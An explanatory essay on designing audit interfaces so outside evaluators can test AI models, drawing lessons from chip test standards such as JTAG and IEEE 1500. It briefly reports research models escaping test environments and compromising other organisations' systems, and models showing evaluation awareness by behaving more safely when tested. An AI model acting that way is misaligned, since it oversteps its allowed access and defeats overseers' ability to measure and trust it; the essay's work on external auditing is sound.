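# Standard audit interfaces for AI systems: designing models so that outsiders can test them

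## What an audit interface is and why outside evaluators need one

An audit interface is a technical system, with rules for its use, that lets someone outside an AI company test one of the company's models. The idea comes from design for testability, the practice of adding features to a product during design so that people can test it later. Computer chip makers have done this for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. Outside evaluators test the most capable models through whatever access the developer grants, for as long as the developer allows it.

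In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, carried out a typical outside evaluation of Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Opus 5.5. It set out to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research inside Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had remote access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It did not try to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it would behave as people intend. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

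Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon reach the usage cap, and that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. A cap matters because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose a model gives usable help with a weapon in one of every 10,000 answers to a certain kind of request. After release, a million such requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. An evaluator who can send only 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90), and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

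### How a model turns input into output

What else an evaluator could ask for, besides more queries, depends on what happens inside a language model between the question and the answer.

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The software cuts the input into tokens and swaps each token for a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer combines them with the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, to produce new lists for the next layer. The intermediate numbers are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. At the end comes one raw score, or logit, for each token that could follow, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

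p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and n is the number of possible tokens. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Many recent models use this same loop to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

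Someone who reads only the answer therefore sees a small part of what the computation produced. In the example, an evaluator who receives log-probabilities (the logarithms of those three numbers) learns from one query that the third token has a 9% chance, while one who receives only text has to estimate this by repeating the query many times and counting how often the token appears.

The developer chooses which of these numbers leave its computers. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. The evaluator's program sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return whatever the developer has decided to include. That is usually text and little else, but an API could also let the evaluator request the activations at a certain layer, or start a round of further training on the evaluator's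 data, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

A deployed AI system also includes software around the model: a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text), filters that block some inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and programs that let the model work through long tasks in many steps. An evaluator who sees a harmless answer may not know whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or the system prompt told it to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this confusion as a reason to show evaluators the system prompt. The public version of a product is also a poor substitute for special access because, as the forum post *Model access for third parties* (2026) points out, it comes with refusals and policies that do not apply to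 the developer's own staff.

Testing only the bare model would be the opposite mistake. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration noted in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that evaluators will frequently also need the surrounding software to run the model in its working environment. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual safeguards), and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026).

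Researchers sort these kinds of access with terms from software testing, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted to AI:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds limited internals or controls, such as log-probabilities, some activations, or fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data.
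- White-box access lets an evaluator read and change the model's internals, directly or through an interface, including weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change in an input or a weight would shift the output).
- Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is probably the most important idea in their scheme for designing an audit interface, because it separates how deeply an outsider can test the model from what the outsider can take away.

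### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

An external evaluation is meant to inform a decision, usually whether to release a model and with what safeguards. It can miss a dangerous capability or report one that the model lacks, and Charnock and colleagues argue that better access reduces both errors. Developers also test their own models, which they know better than anyone else does, but they are racing to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. As evidence that outside testing adds to internal testing, it cites government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers dealt with these problems before release.

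Without such access, the public has to take the developer's word. Thorsten Holz, a security researcher, made this complaint in *Who checks what AI can do?* (Science, 2026), after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this but observes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. With an audit interface, evaluators could try to reproduce the behaviour, provided the developer had kept the model version in question and opened it to them. They would still not have learned of the incident through the interface, because it gives access to the model and not to the company's records of what the model did.

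Evaluating a model is different from auditing a company. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They want audits to cover whole companies because a model can do harm without ever being released to the public. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished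 model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Two METR studies that covered the same Anthropic model show the difference in practice. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using API access and some information that Anthropic supplied. It judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the same version of the model and drew on much more internal information. METR refers readers to it for its broader understanding of how far Anthropic has automated its research, but it opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its highest-level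 conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them and have to trust METR where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than "independent assessment" might suggest.

An audit interface is for testing the AI system. A company auditor would use it in addition to interviews, internal documents and security reviews.

### Four demands on an interface

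A usable interface has to let evaluators find faults, protect the developer's secrets and security, show the system that is really in use, and cost little enough that people use it.

The purpose of an audit interface is to help evaluators find faults, and that favours deeper access. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers must guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that this approach has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

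Developers also have reasons to limit what they share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Test access can also reveal sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who collects enough log-probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's architecture. An evaluator who studies the safety filters learns where they are weak. These risks are real, though developers have an interest in overstating them.

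It is hard to ensure that an audit tests the system really in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds if the evaluator queries the same system that users get, and if the system treats evaluators and users alike. But a developer may change a model between the test and the release, or adjust the software around it a week later. Some models also show evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) defines as the capability to tell testing from deployment and adapt to it, for instance by behaving more safely. Black-box results then show only how the system behaves when it has detected a test. Testing the system in use can also conflict with finding faults, because removing the safeguards shows more of what a model can do but produces a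 version that the public will not use. An evaluator therefore needs both versions and needs to know which is which.

Audits cost money for developers, who have to assign staff to set up and supervise secure access, and for evaluators, who have to pay for large tests. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce this expense but not eliminate it, and they warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear a cost that their competitors avoid. A shared standard could lower costs because developers and evaluators would no longer have to negotiate terms for each new evaluation.

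Chip makers faced much of the same problem earlier. Nearly all of a finished chip's signals are sealed inside its package, so a tester who can reach only the outer pins is in roughly the same position as a black-box evaluator. Engineers responded by building test access into the design and writing standards for it. The best known is JTAG, a 1990 standard for a small test port. They had to keep the added circuitry cheap because every chip carries it, and they later had to stop attackers from using the same access to extract secrets.

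The comparison with chip testing fails in two ways. A chip tester knows the right output from the chip's specification, but nobody can write down the correct response to every request a language model might receive. A chip tester also normally has the actual part that will go into the product, while an AI evaluator has only a connection to a server and usually has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

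## How electronics built test access into chips

Chips are hard to test from their pins mainly because they have memory. A digital chip's logic contains thousands or millions of storage elements, which each hold one bit (a 0 or a 1) from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, depending on what the chip did earlier. Just 100 storage elements can hold about 10^30 different combinations of bits.

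Engineers describe the difficulty in terms of controllability, which is how easily a tester can set an internal signal to a chosen value, and observability, which is how easily the tester can read one. Texas Instruments' *IEEE Std 1149.1 (JTAG) Testability Primer* (1997) treats these as the two halves of any test, in which the tester puts the system into a known state, gives it a known input, and checks whether it does what it should.

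Setting and observing a chip's internal state can be very hard for a tester who can reach only the pins. Suppose part of a chip counts clock ticks and sends an alarm signal when all 40 bits of the counter are 1. To trigger the alarm, the tester has to start the counter at zero and wait about 2^40 ticks, which takes about six hours at 50 million ticks a second. If the alarm signal goes to other logic instead of a pin, the tester may see a fault only much later, or never, because other signals can mask it.

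### Scan chains

Scan design gives the tester direct access to the storage elements. The designer puts a small switch in front of each one. In normal operation, the element takes its next bit from the chip's logic. In test mode, it takes its neighbour's bit, so the elements form a long line, called the scan chain, with an input pin at one end and an output pin at the other. Every bit moves one place along the chain at each clock tick. Abraham (2020) explains in *Design for Testability* that this reduces testing any circuit to testing the logic between the storage elements, which has no memory of its own.

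A scan test has four steps:

1. The tester switches the chip to test mode and shifts in a pattern, one bit per tick, until every storage element holds a chosen value.
2. The tester sets the ordinary input pins, switches the chip back to normal mode and runs the clock for one cycle. The logic works on the chosen values, and the storage elements capture the results.
3. The tester returns the chip to test mode and shifts the captured bits out.
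4. The tester compares them with the bits that a fault-free chip would produce, which software has worked out in advance from the design.

A chip might have three storage elements, A, B and C, where C should become 1 only if A and B both hold 1. The tester shifts in 1, 1 and 0 and runs one clock cycle. C should then hold 1. If a defect has fixed the wire from A at 0 (a "stuck-at" fault), C captures a 0 instead, and the wrong bit comes out at the end of the chain. The alarm on the 40-bit counter is just as easy to check, because the tester can shift in 40 ones and skip the six hours of counting.

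While the results of one pattern shift out, the next pattern shifts in behind them. Each pattern therefore takes L cycles of shifting, where L is the number of storage elements in the chain, plus one cycle to capture. After the last pattern the tester needs another L cycles to empty the chain. For P patterns the test takes

T = (L + 1)P + L clock cycles.

Testing a chip that has 100,000 storage elements in one chain with 5,000 patterns takes 500,105,000 cycles, or about 10 seconds with a 50 MHz shift clock. This is a long time for a factory that makes millions of chips. Designers therefore divide the elements among several chains that shift at the same time, and the longest chain determines how long the test takes. With 100 chains of 1,000 elements, the same patterns take 5,006,000 cycles, or about 0.1 seconds. Each chain needs its own input and output, but these can use ordinary pins during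 the test.

*Design for Testability (DFT)* (Agrawal and Bushnell, 2001) compares one circuit with and without scan. The circuit is a standard research benchmark with 2,781 logic gates and 179 storage elements.

| | Without scan | With scan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 4,603 possible faults that the test detects | 70.0% | 99.1% |
| Computer time to generate the patterns | 5,533 seconds | 5 seconds |
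| Number of patterns | 414 | 585 |
| Clock cycles to run the test | 414 | 105,662 |
| Extra gates | none | 15.66% |

No test could have detected the faults that the scan test missed. Scan made such a difference because the pattern-generating software could treat every storage element as an extra input and an extra output, so for test purposes the circuit had 214 inputs instead of 35. The test also became about 250 times longer. This hardly matters for a circuit this size (105,662 cycles at 50 MHz take two milliseconds), but it explains why test time became the main running cost of scan on large chips.

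### From probes to a common standard

Scan chains help a chip's maker. A company that buys chips and solders them to a circuit board instead needs to find bad joints, broken tracks and tracks that touch. The usual tool was a "bed of nails", a fixture that pressed many probes against metal points across the board. During the 1980s, chips became smaller and their pins moved closer together. Semiconductor Engineering's *IEEE 1149 Boundary Scan Test* explains that newer packages also hid the contacts underneath the chip, where no probe could reach.

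Testing through the board's edge connector was a poor substitute. Texas Instruments' *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1996) notes that these tests became much longer and harder to write as boards grew more complex, and that they could not locate failures precisely enough to guide repairs. Even with a good probe, a tester checking whether a joint conducts first had to make the chip on one side of it produce a known signal, which could take a long sequence of inputs if the chip was complex.

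In 1985 a group of European companies formed the Joint European Test Action Group. North American companies joined in 1986, and it became the Joint Test Action Group, or JTAG. Its early contributors included AT&T, DEC, Ericsson, IBM, Philips, Siemens and Texas Instruments. The University of Cincinnati's *Boundary Scan* lists two competing test buses that IBM and others proposed in 1986. In 1988 JTAG offered its design to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. According to IEEE (2001), the committee accepted JTAG's approach, and JTAG's technical subcommittee became the core of the group that wrote the standard. IEEE approved it in February 1990 as IEEE 1149.1, though most engineers still call it JTAG.

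The standard replaces the physical probe with boundary cells, which are storage elements placed beside the chip's signal pins, one for each pin. In normal use, signals pass straight through the cells. In test mode, the cells form a scan chain around the edge of the chip, and the tester can use them to set or read each pin without touching it.

To check a track between two chips, the tester shifts a 1 into the cell at the first chip's output pin, which drives it onto the track. The cell at the second chip's input pin captures whatever arrives, and the tester shifts it out. Another pattern does the same with a 0. To find tracks that touch each other, the tester gives every track its own sequence of bits over several patterns, since two touching tracks will show the same sequence at the far end. Ten patterns allow 1,024 sequences, which is enough for 1,022 tracks after excluding all zeros and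 all ones, since a dead track could also produce those. The number of patterns depends on the number of tracks and hardly at all on the chips' complexity.

### The test port

The tester reaches all this through the test access port, which has four required signals:

- the test clock (TCK), which sets the pace of the test circuitry;
- test mode select (TMS), which steers it;
- test data in (TDI);
- test data out (TDO).

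These pins may have no other use. A fifth signal, for reset, is needed only on chips whose test circuitry does not reset itself at power-up. A board's designer can connect each chip's data output to the next chip's data input, so that one port serves the whole board.

A controller with 16 states operates the port. At every tick of the test clock, it reads TMS and moves to one of two next states, depending on whether TMS is 0 or 1. Two of the states are reset and idle. The other 14 form two matching sets of seven, one for loading an instruction and one for loading data. In both sets the important steps are capture, shift and update. New bits take effect only at the update step, so the pins hold steady while data moves through the cells. Holding TMS at 1 for five ticks resets the controller from any state, so a tester that has lost track of the current state can always start again. In reset,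 the test circuitry does not interfere with the chip's normal operation.

The instruction decides which register the data passes through and what the boundary cells do. The 1990 standard required three instructions:

- BYPASS sends the data through a single storage element, so that it skips the chip's boundary cells. On a board with ten chips of 200 cells each, a tester interested in one chip can shift 209 bits instead of 2,000.
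- SAMPLE/PRELOAD records the signals at the pins while the chip carries on working, or loads the cells before a test. IEEE split it into two instructions in 2001.
- EXTEST takes over the pins to test the connections between chips, as in the example above.

Optional instructions can test the chip's own logic through the boundary cells, start a self-test, or read out a 32-bit code with the manufacturer, part number and version. The port can also reach scan chains inside the chip. Makers may add their own instructions, including private ones that they do not document for customers.

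The port works the same way on every chip, but chips have different numbers of cells, in different orders, and the maker chooses the binary codes for many of the instructions. A tester therefore needs a machine-readable description of each chip, written in the Boundary-Scan Description Language (BSDL). The engineers Kenneth Parker and Stig Oresjo proposed the language in 1990, and IEEE approved it in 1994. In 2001, when BSDL was already in wide use, IEEE made it compulsory for documenting compliant chips.

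With these files and a list of the board's connections, software can write the connection test automatically. *JTAG/IEEE 1149.1 Design Considerations* (Young, 1996) repeats a trade magazine's comparison of two Intel processors. Writing a test program took seven weeks for the 386 and ten hours for the 486, which had JTAG, or two hours if the supplier provided the description file. The port accounted for most of the saving, but the file cut the remaining work by four-fifths. An incorrect file can spoil the whole test, and Texas Instruments urges designers to check both the file and the port before relying on them.

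According to IEEE's text, boundary scan helps with only part of testing a board. A full test confirms that each component works, that the connections are right, and that the finished product does its job. The boundary cells help with the first two, but the third still requires someone to run the product.

The standard also needed revision as chips changed. Siemens, which sells chip-testing software, says the original approach did not scale well once designers began filling chips with ready-made blocks. A revised 1149.1 appeared in 2013, and IEEE 1687, a separate standard for reaching test instruments inside chips, followed in 2014.

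### What test access costs and saves

Scan takes up space on a chip and slows the chip down. In a lecture, Agrawal and Bushnell give measurements for a chip with 2,000 gates. Adding scan in the simplest way increased its area by 16.93% and cut its clock rate to 87% of the original. A better layout brought the extra area down to 11.90% and the clock rate up to 91%. This chip is close to a bad case because storage elements filled nearly half of its cell area. For a chip with 100,000 gates and 2,000 storage elements, they calculate that scan adds 6.7% more gates, before counting the extra wiring. The slowdown comes mostly from the switch in front of each storage element, which adds about two gate delays to the signal's path. Their rule of thumb is about 10% more area and 5% less speed, both smaller than the effects measured on the 2,000-gate chip.

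Boundary cells probably take up much less chip area than full scan, because there is only about one per pin. According to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, the circuitry around each pin is already large, so a cell beside it adds relatively little. Measured figures are harder to find for boundary cells than for scan.

Engineers later found ways to reduce the time and data a test needs. More chains make a test shorter, but they also need more pins and more data from the tester. Test compression avoids this with a small circuit on the chip that expands a little incoming data into full patterns for many short chains. *Embedded deterministic test*, which introduced one such method, reports 10 to 100 times less test data and test time, with no change to the chip's main logic. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, several companies claimed at least a tenfold reduction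 in data with more than 99% test coverage, and a hundredfold reduction for certain designs. These are the suppliers' own claims, but even a tenfold reduction in test time would shorten the 0.1-second test in the earlier example to about 0.01 seconds.

Built-in self-test also puts the pattern generator on the chip, along with a circuit that condenses the results into a short signature. A simple generator produces roughly random patterns, and some faults show up only under very particular ones. Kiefer, Vranken and colleagues (2000), in *Application of Deterministic Logic BIST on Industrial Circuits*, tried self-test on 30 circuits from Philips products. With 10,000 random patterns, the test caught between 82% and 99.8% of detectable faults, depending on the circuit. They then added logic that changed a few bits in patterns that detected no new faults, so that these patterns would target the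 missed ones. With this logic, the test caught every detectable fault, and the circuits typically needed 5% to 15% more area. They did not lay out the finished circuits, so the actual increase may differ.

The method saves money because the external tester can be simpler and cheaper when the chip does most of the testing. Kiefer and colleagues also point out that clock speeds inside chips had been rising by 30% a year while the accuracy of external testers improved by only 12%. For some speed tests, it was becoming better to measure inside the chip than from outside. Even so, Philips was not yet using the method in its commercial chips.

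### Why companies adopted the standard without a law

IEEE calls use of the standard "wholly voluntary", but it still spread. In 1994, four years after the standard was approved, Texas Instruments reported that 22 makers of custom chips, 12 makers of programmable chips and 24 suppliers of standard parts supported it, and that those 24 suppliers together offered more than 120 parts that did so.

Chip testing circuitry was adopted mainly because the companies paying for it could also save money with it. Young reproduces a cost model from Philips for a factory that makes 200,000 boards a year, with 12 custom chips on each. In the model, each chip costs $25 and boundary scan adds 1% to that price.

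| Yearly cost | With boundary scan | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Test circuitry in the chips | $600,000 | none |
| Writing test programs | $75,000 | $450,000 |
| Diagnosing faulty boards | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Testers | $75,000 | $830,000 |
| Test fixtures | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Labour | $375,000 | $575,000 |
| Total | $1,325,000 | $2,555,000 |

The test circuitry is the largest expense in the boundary-scan column, yet the factory's total cost falls by almost half. Much of the saving comes from the testers, because the factory in the model buys three at $75,000 each instead of five at $500,000 each. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the circuitry adds 1% to the price of each chip. At a little over 3%, the saving would disappear.

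These figures come from people who wanted the standard to succeed. The model first appeared in a 1993 book by engineers who had contributed to the standard, and Young's employer, Texas Instruments, sold boundary-scan parts. Young's success stories also come from satisfied users, such as AT&T, which cut the time to test and debug some products from six weeks to two days. The true average saving was probably smaller, but a manufacturer could decide by putting its own figures into the same table instead of trusting the average.

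A proprietary design would have brought much less of this benefit. Boundary scan can fully test a connection between two chips only if both chips have it, and a board usually carries chips from several suppliers. According to Texas Instruments, the early contributors saw that only a nonproprietary design would persuade others to offer compatible chips, test equipment and software. Several of those contributors, including IBM, Philips and Siemens, made both chips and the equipment that contained them. As chip users, they recovered what they had spent on adding the extra circuitry.

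Adoption was harder where the people who bore the cost were not the ones who benefited. Electronic Design's *Reducing the Cost of Test With Boundary Scan* attributes slow acceptance at some companies to the price of the components, the small number of parts that supported the technology, and the limits on what it could test. Lecture notes from National Tsing Hua University attribute the earlier neglect of design for testability in general to managers, who were short-sighted, hurried to reach the market, and ignored costs over the product's whole life. Adding test circuitry made a design team's chip larger and delayed it, while the savings went to the factory and the repair department. The separation between who pays and who benefits is greater in an outside audit of an AI model, because the developer pays for the access and much of the benefit goes to the public.

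## How chip makers limited what test access reveals

A company that adds a JTAG port to its chips gives the same port to customers, competitors and attackers. The 1990 standard limited what they could learn mainly by requiring access only to the signals at the chip's pins, which engineers could already measure with a probe on older boards. The required instructions don't reveal the logic between the pins, and the chip's description file also leaves out the internal circuits.

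IEEE also recommends that chips offer at least one of the two optional instructions for testing their own logic. One of these starts a self-test, which shows the buyer whether the chip works without revealing what the test did.

Boundary scan can still expose secret data that passes through a chip's pins. For instance, if a processor keeps unencrypted data in a separate memory chip, a tester who controls the processor's pins may be able to read that memory.

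### Private instructions

Makers often want more access to their own chips than they give buyers. The standard therefore distinguishes public instructions, which the maker documents for buyers, from private ones, which are meant only for the maker's design checks, factory tests and fault diagnosis. The maker need not document private instructions, but it must identify any code that could make the chip operate hazardously. For example, a private instruction might turn inputs into outputs and damage neighbouring chips on a board.

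IEEE's stated reason for this rule is that results from these tests may differ between versions of a chip, which would make them hard for buyers to use. But the rule also lets makers keep their deepest test functions secret, and many do. XJTAG's *JTAG Instructions*, part of the manual for a commercial test tool, notes that makers' additional instructions are often not publicly documented, so the tool does not use them automatically.

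Leaving an instruction undocumented does not lock it. Intel's manual for its PXA255 processor describes a five-bit instruction register, which allows only 32 codes. Anyone connected to such a port could try them all in a fraction of a second, at some risk to the chip. The standard also makes private instructions easier to spot. It requires every unused code to act like BYPASS, so a code that does anything else must have a function.

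### Testing a circuit block without seeing its design

By the late 1990s, companies were assembling systems on single chips from ready-made circuit blocks, called cores. A core might be a processor, a memory or a video decoder, and it often came from another company. This created a new testing problem, because the buyer of a core receives only a description of a circuit, while a board maker buys chips that their maker has already tested. Nobody can check the circuit for manufacturing defects until a factory has made the buyer's entire chip.

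The buyer of a chip core has to test it, but many suppliers will not reveal how it works. They may deliver only a finished layout or an encrypted circuit description, and the buyer then cannot generate test patterns. *An Industrial Approach to Core-Based System Chip Testing* (Marinissen, 2002) describes how Philips dealt with this problem.

An IEEE working group took up the problem in 1997, and IEEE approved the resulting standard, IEEE 1500, in 2005. IEC's *Standard Testability Method for Embedded Core-based Integrated Circuits* (2007), the International Electrotechnical Commission's edition of the same text, gives its aim as making tests reusable while preserving the intellectual property in the cores. A test under the standard works like this:

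1. The supplier, who has the full design, adds scan chains to the core and generates test patterns, with the correct response to each.
2. The supplier puts a wrapper around the core. This is much like JTAG's boundary scan moved inside the chip, with a cell at each of the core's inputs and outputs, an instruction register, a bypass and a small serial port.
3. The supplier writes a file in the Core Test Language (CTL) that describes the wrapper's signals, their timing and the test patterns.
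4. The buyer places the core on a chip and connects the wrapper to the chip's pins. Software translates the supplier's test, which assumes direct contact with the core, into a test that works from the pins.
5. Once the factory has made the chip, the tester switches the wrapper to its inward-facing mode. The wrapper now controls the core's inputs and records its outputs, and the tester compares the results with the supplier's list.

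The wrapper has an outward-facing mode for testing the wiring around the core. It does not interfere in normal use. The standard also defines a safe state that prevents a test of one block from disturbing or damaging another.

The translation in step 4 changes only the protocol, which is the set of instructions for delivering the patterns. Suppose a core has four inputs and one of its patterns is 1011. On one chip, the tester might shift those four bits straight in from a pin. On another, the bits might first have to pass through a second core's bypass, which takes an extra clock tick. The pattern is 1011 on both chips, so the supplier can write one test for all its customers.

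*CTL the language for describing core-based test* (Kapur, Lousberg and colleagues, 2001) introduced CTL as a language for describing everything a buyer needs to reuse test patterns. A supplier can deliver a core with a CTL file but no wrapper. *IEEE Standard 1500 Compliance Verification for Embedded Cores* (Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2008) explains that such a core counts as "ready" instead of "compliant", and that the buyer can generate the wrapper from the file.

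The hardware standard is still active. Its revised edition, IEEE's *Testability Method for Embedded Core-based Integrated Circuits* (2022), has the same aim of protecting intellectual property. IEEE (2006) published the standard's language, CTL, as a separate standard but made it inactive in March 2022 under a rule for standards that have gone ten years without revision. Companies may still use CTL, but nobody is formally responsible for keeping it up to date.

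### What the buyer pays for the supplier's secrecy

Keeping designs secret meant that testing required more hardware. In the 1980s, Philips considered dedicated test wiring too expensive, so it sent test data through neighbouring blocks instead. This worked only if engineers knew how data passed through those blocks. According to Marinissen, Philips changed its approach and developed its own test wrapper, before IEEE 1500 existed, partly because designs were hidden.

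On a Philips chip for digital cameras, the wrappers and their wiring took up 3.2% of the area, and scan chains inside the cores took up another 4.5%. The wrapper share was only 0.5% for a large processor that filled most of the chip, but 22.1% for a small peripheral block, because a wrapper needs a cell for every input and output no matter how little logic the core contains. Philips left its smallest block unwrapped and tested it together with the wiring between the cores.

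The buyer also depends on the quality of the supplier's patterns, which is probably the more serious cost. Test engineers often estimate the share of faulty parts among those that pass a test as

D = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

where Y is the share of parts that come out of the factory without defects, and T is the share of possible faults that the patterns detect. If Y is 80% and T is 99%, about 0.22% of the cores that pass are faulty. If T is really 90%, the figure is about 2.2%, ten times as many.

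The buyer cannot easily check T, because calculating it means simulating faults in the hidden design. Philips's internal rules required suppliers to state the fault coverage of each set of patterns, but those figures still came from the supplier. Even an honest supplier may choose patterns badly, since it often does not know which factory will make the chip, what defects are common there, or how thorough a test the buyer can afford.

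Buyers can at least check the wrapper, and Benso and colleagues propose a three-stage method. Software checks the grammar of the CTL file, then its contents against the standard's rules, and finally simulates the wrapper to see whether it behaves as described. They consider this necessary because the standard has many rules that designers can easily forget or misread, and they warn that without a systematic method the check can cost more than designing the core. A wrapper that passes will deliver the supplier's test patterns correctly, but the patterns themselves may still be poor.

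### Reaching instruments inside a chip

Modern chips can contain thousands of embedded instruments, such as temperature sensors, self-test circuits and speed monitors. If they all sat on one scan chain, a tester would have to shift data through every instrument to get a single temperature reading. IEEE 1687 avoids this by allowing a network that the tester can rearrange.

The main component is the segment insertion bit, a one-bit switch on the scan path. Data passes through the segment behind the switch when the bit is 1 and skips it when the bit is 0. The tester sets these switches by shifting bits through the same path that carries the test data.

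Connecting 1,000 instruments of 32 bits each in a single chain would make the chain 32,000 bits long. A designer could instead arrange the instruments behind three levels of switches, with ten switches in each group. The tester shifts 10 bits to open a switch at the top level, 20 to open one at the next level, and 30 to open the one in front of the instrument. The path is then 62 bits long, so the first reading takes 122 bits of shifting, and each further reading takes 62.

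Two kinds of file describe how to use the network. A file in the Instrument Connectivity Language (ICL) describes the instruments' connections and how they join the network. A file in the Procedural Description Language (PDL) contains the procedures, such as starting a self-test and reading its result. Engineers can write a procedure for the instrument alone, and software then uses the ICL file to work out which bits to send from the chip's pins.

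According to Electronic Design, an ICL file contains only the information needed to write to an instrument or read from it, and does not reproduce the design. A supplier can therefore sell a sensor with a procedure for operating it and keep its circuit secret. But the file also shows what a tester can reach, which would be useful to an attacker too.

### How scan access exposed a cipher key

These standards protect a chip's design, but a scan chain also gives access to the data that a working chip holds. *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations of Data Encryption Standard* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2004) showed that this data could include an encryption chip's secret key.

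Their target used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 2^56 possible keys, or about 7 × 10^16. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds. The relationship between the message, the key and the output is still fairly simple after one round, but extremely complicated after all 16. The cipher's security depends on outsiders never seeing the values between rounds, but the chip has to keep those values in storage elements, which scan design makes readable.

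In a simulated attack, Yang and colleagues recovered the key with only three input messages. A simulation cannot show how many products on sale were vulnerable, and an attacker would still need a chip with working scan access. But the attack used a scan chain that worked as designed, and it did not require opening the chip's package or finding a flaw in the cipher.

In October 2004, 14 years after IEEE approved JTAG, Information Security News carried a report on a panel of test engineers discussing the conflict between testing and security. Testers need to control and observe everything inside a chip, but security requires that outsiders can do neither. Marinissen was optimistic that makers could resolve this by controlling a chip's life cycle so that nobody could use the test features while the chip held secrets, but Karri was much more pessimistic.

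### Ways to close the port

The simplest defence is a fuse. After the factory test, the maker permanently breaks a connection or sets a bit that the chip can never reset, to disable the test port. This costs almost nothing, but the maker can no longer use the port to find out what went wrong with faulty chips that customers return.

An authenticated port stays closed until the tester proves it has permission. A fixed password is the weakest version, especially if every chip has the same one, because a single leak then opens them all. In a stronger version, the chip sends a random number, the tester signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. The number changes each time, so replaying a recording of an earlier session won't open the port.

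Marinissen prefers life-cycle control, in which test access depends on the stage the chip has reached. During manufacture, the test features are open and the chip holds no real secrets. Before loading the secrets, the maker moves the chip to a stage in which full test access is off. If the chip comes back for repair, it erases the secrets before reopening the test port. A related method disconnects the real key during tests and uses a dummy key instead. This tests the cipher circuit just as well, since a broken wire gives wrong results whatever the key.

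Designers can also lock individual segments of an IEEE 1687 network. A locked switch opens only when certain other bits on the path hold a secret combination. With a 32-bit combination, a path of 1,000 bits and a 50 MHz clock, each attempt takes at least 20 microseconds, so an attacker would need about 12 hours on average to guess it. A 64-bit combination would take about six million years. But the correct bits travel along the path unencrypted, so anyone who records a legitimate session may learn them.

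| Defence | Protection | Main cost | Later diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Closes the port to everyone, though a well-equipped laboratory may get round it | Very small | Lost, even to the maker |
| Authenticated port | Depends on keeping the keys secret | Extra circuitry, and managing keys for years | Available to anyone with a valid key |
| Life-cycle states | Keeps secrets and full test access apart | Control circuitry and strict factory procedures | Available, except for faults that depend on erased data |
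| Locked segments | Protects selected instruments, but not against someone who records the combination | A little circuitry for each lock | Available to anyone with the combination |

A fuse makes sense for a cheap chip that nobody will repair. Life-cycle states combined with an authenticated port look like the best choice for a chip that holds valuable keys and may need diagnosis years later. With this combination, a stolen test key would unlock only a chip that had already erased its secrets.
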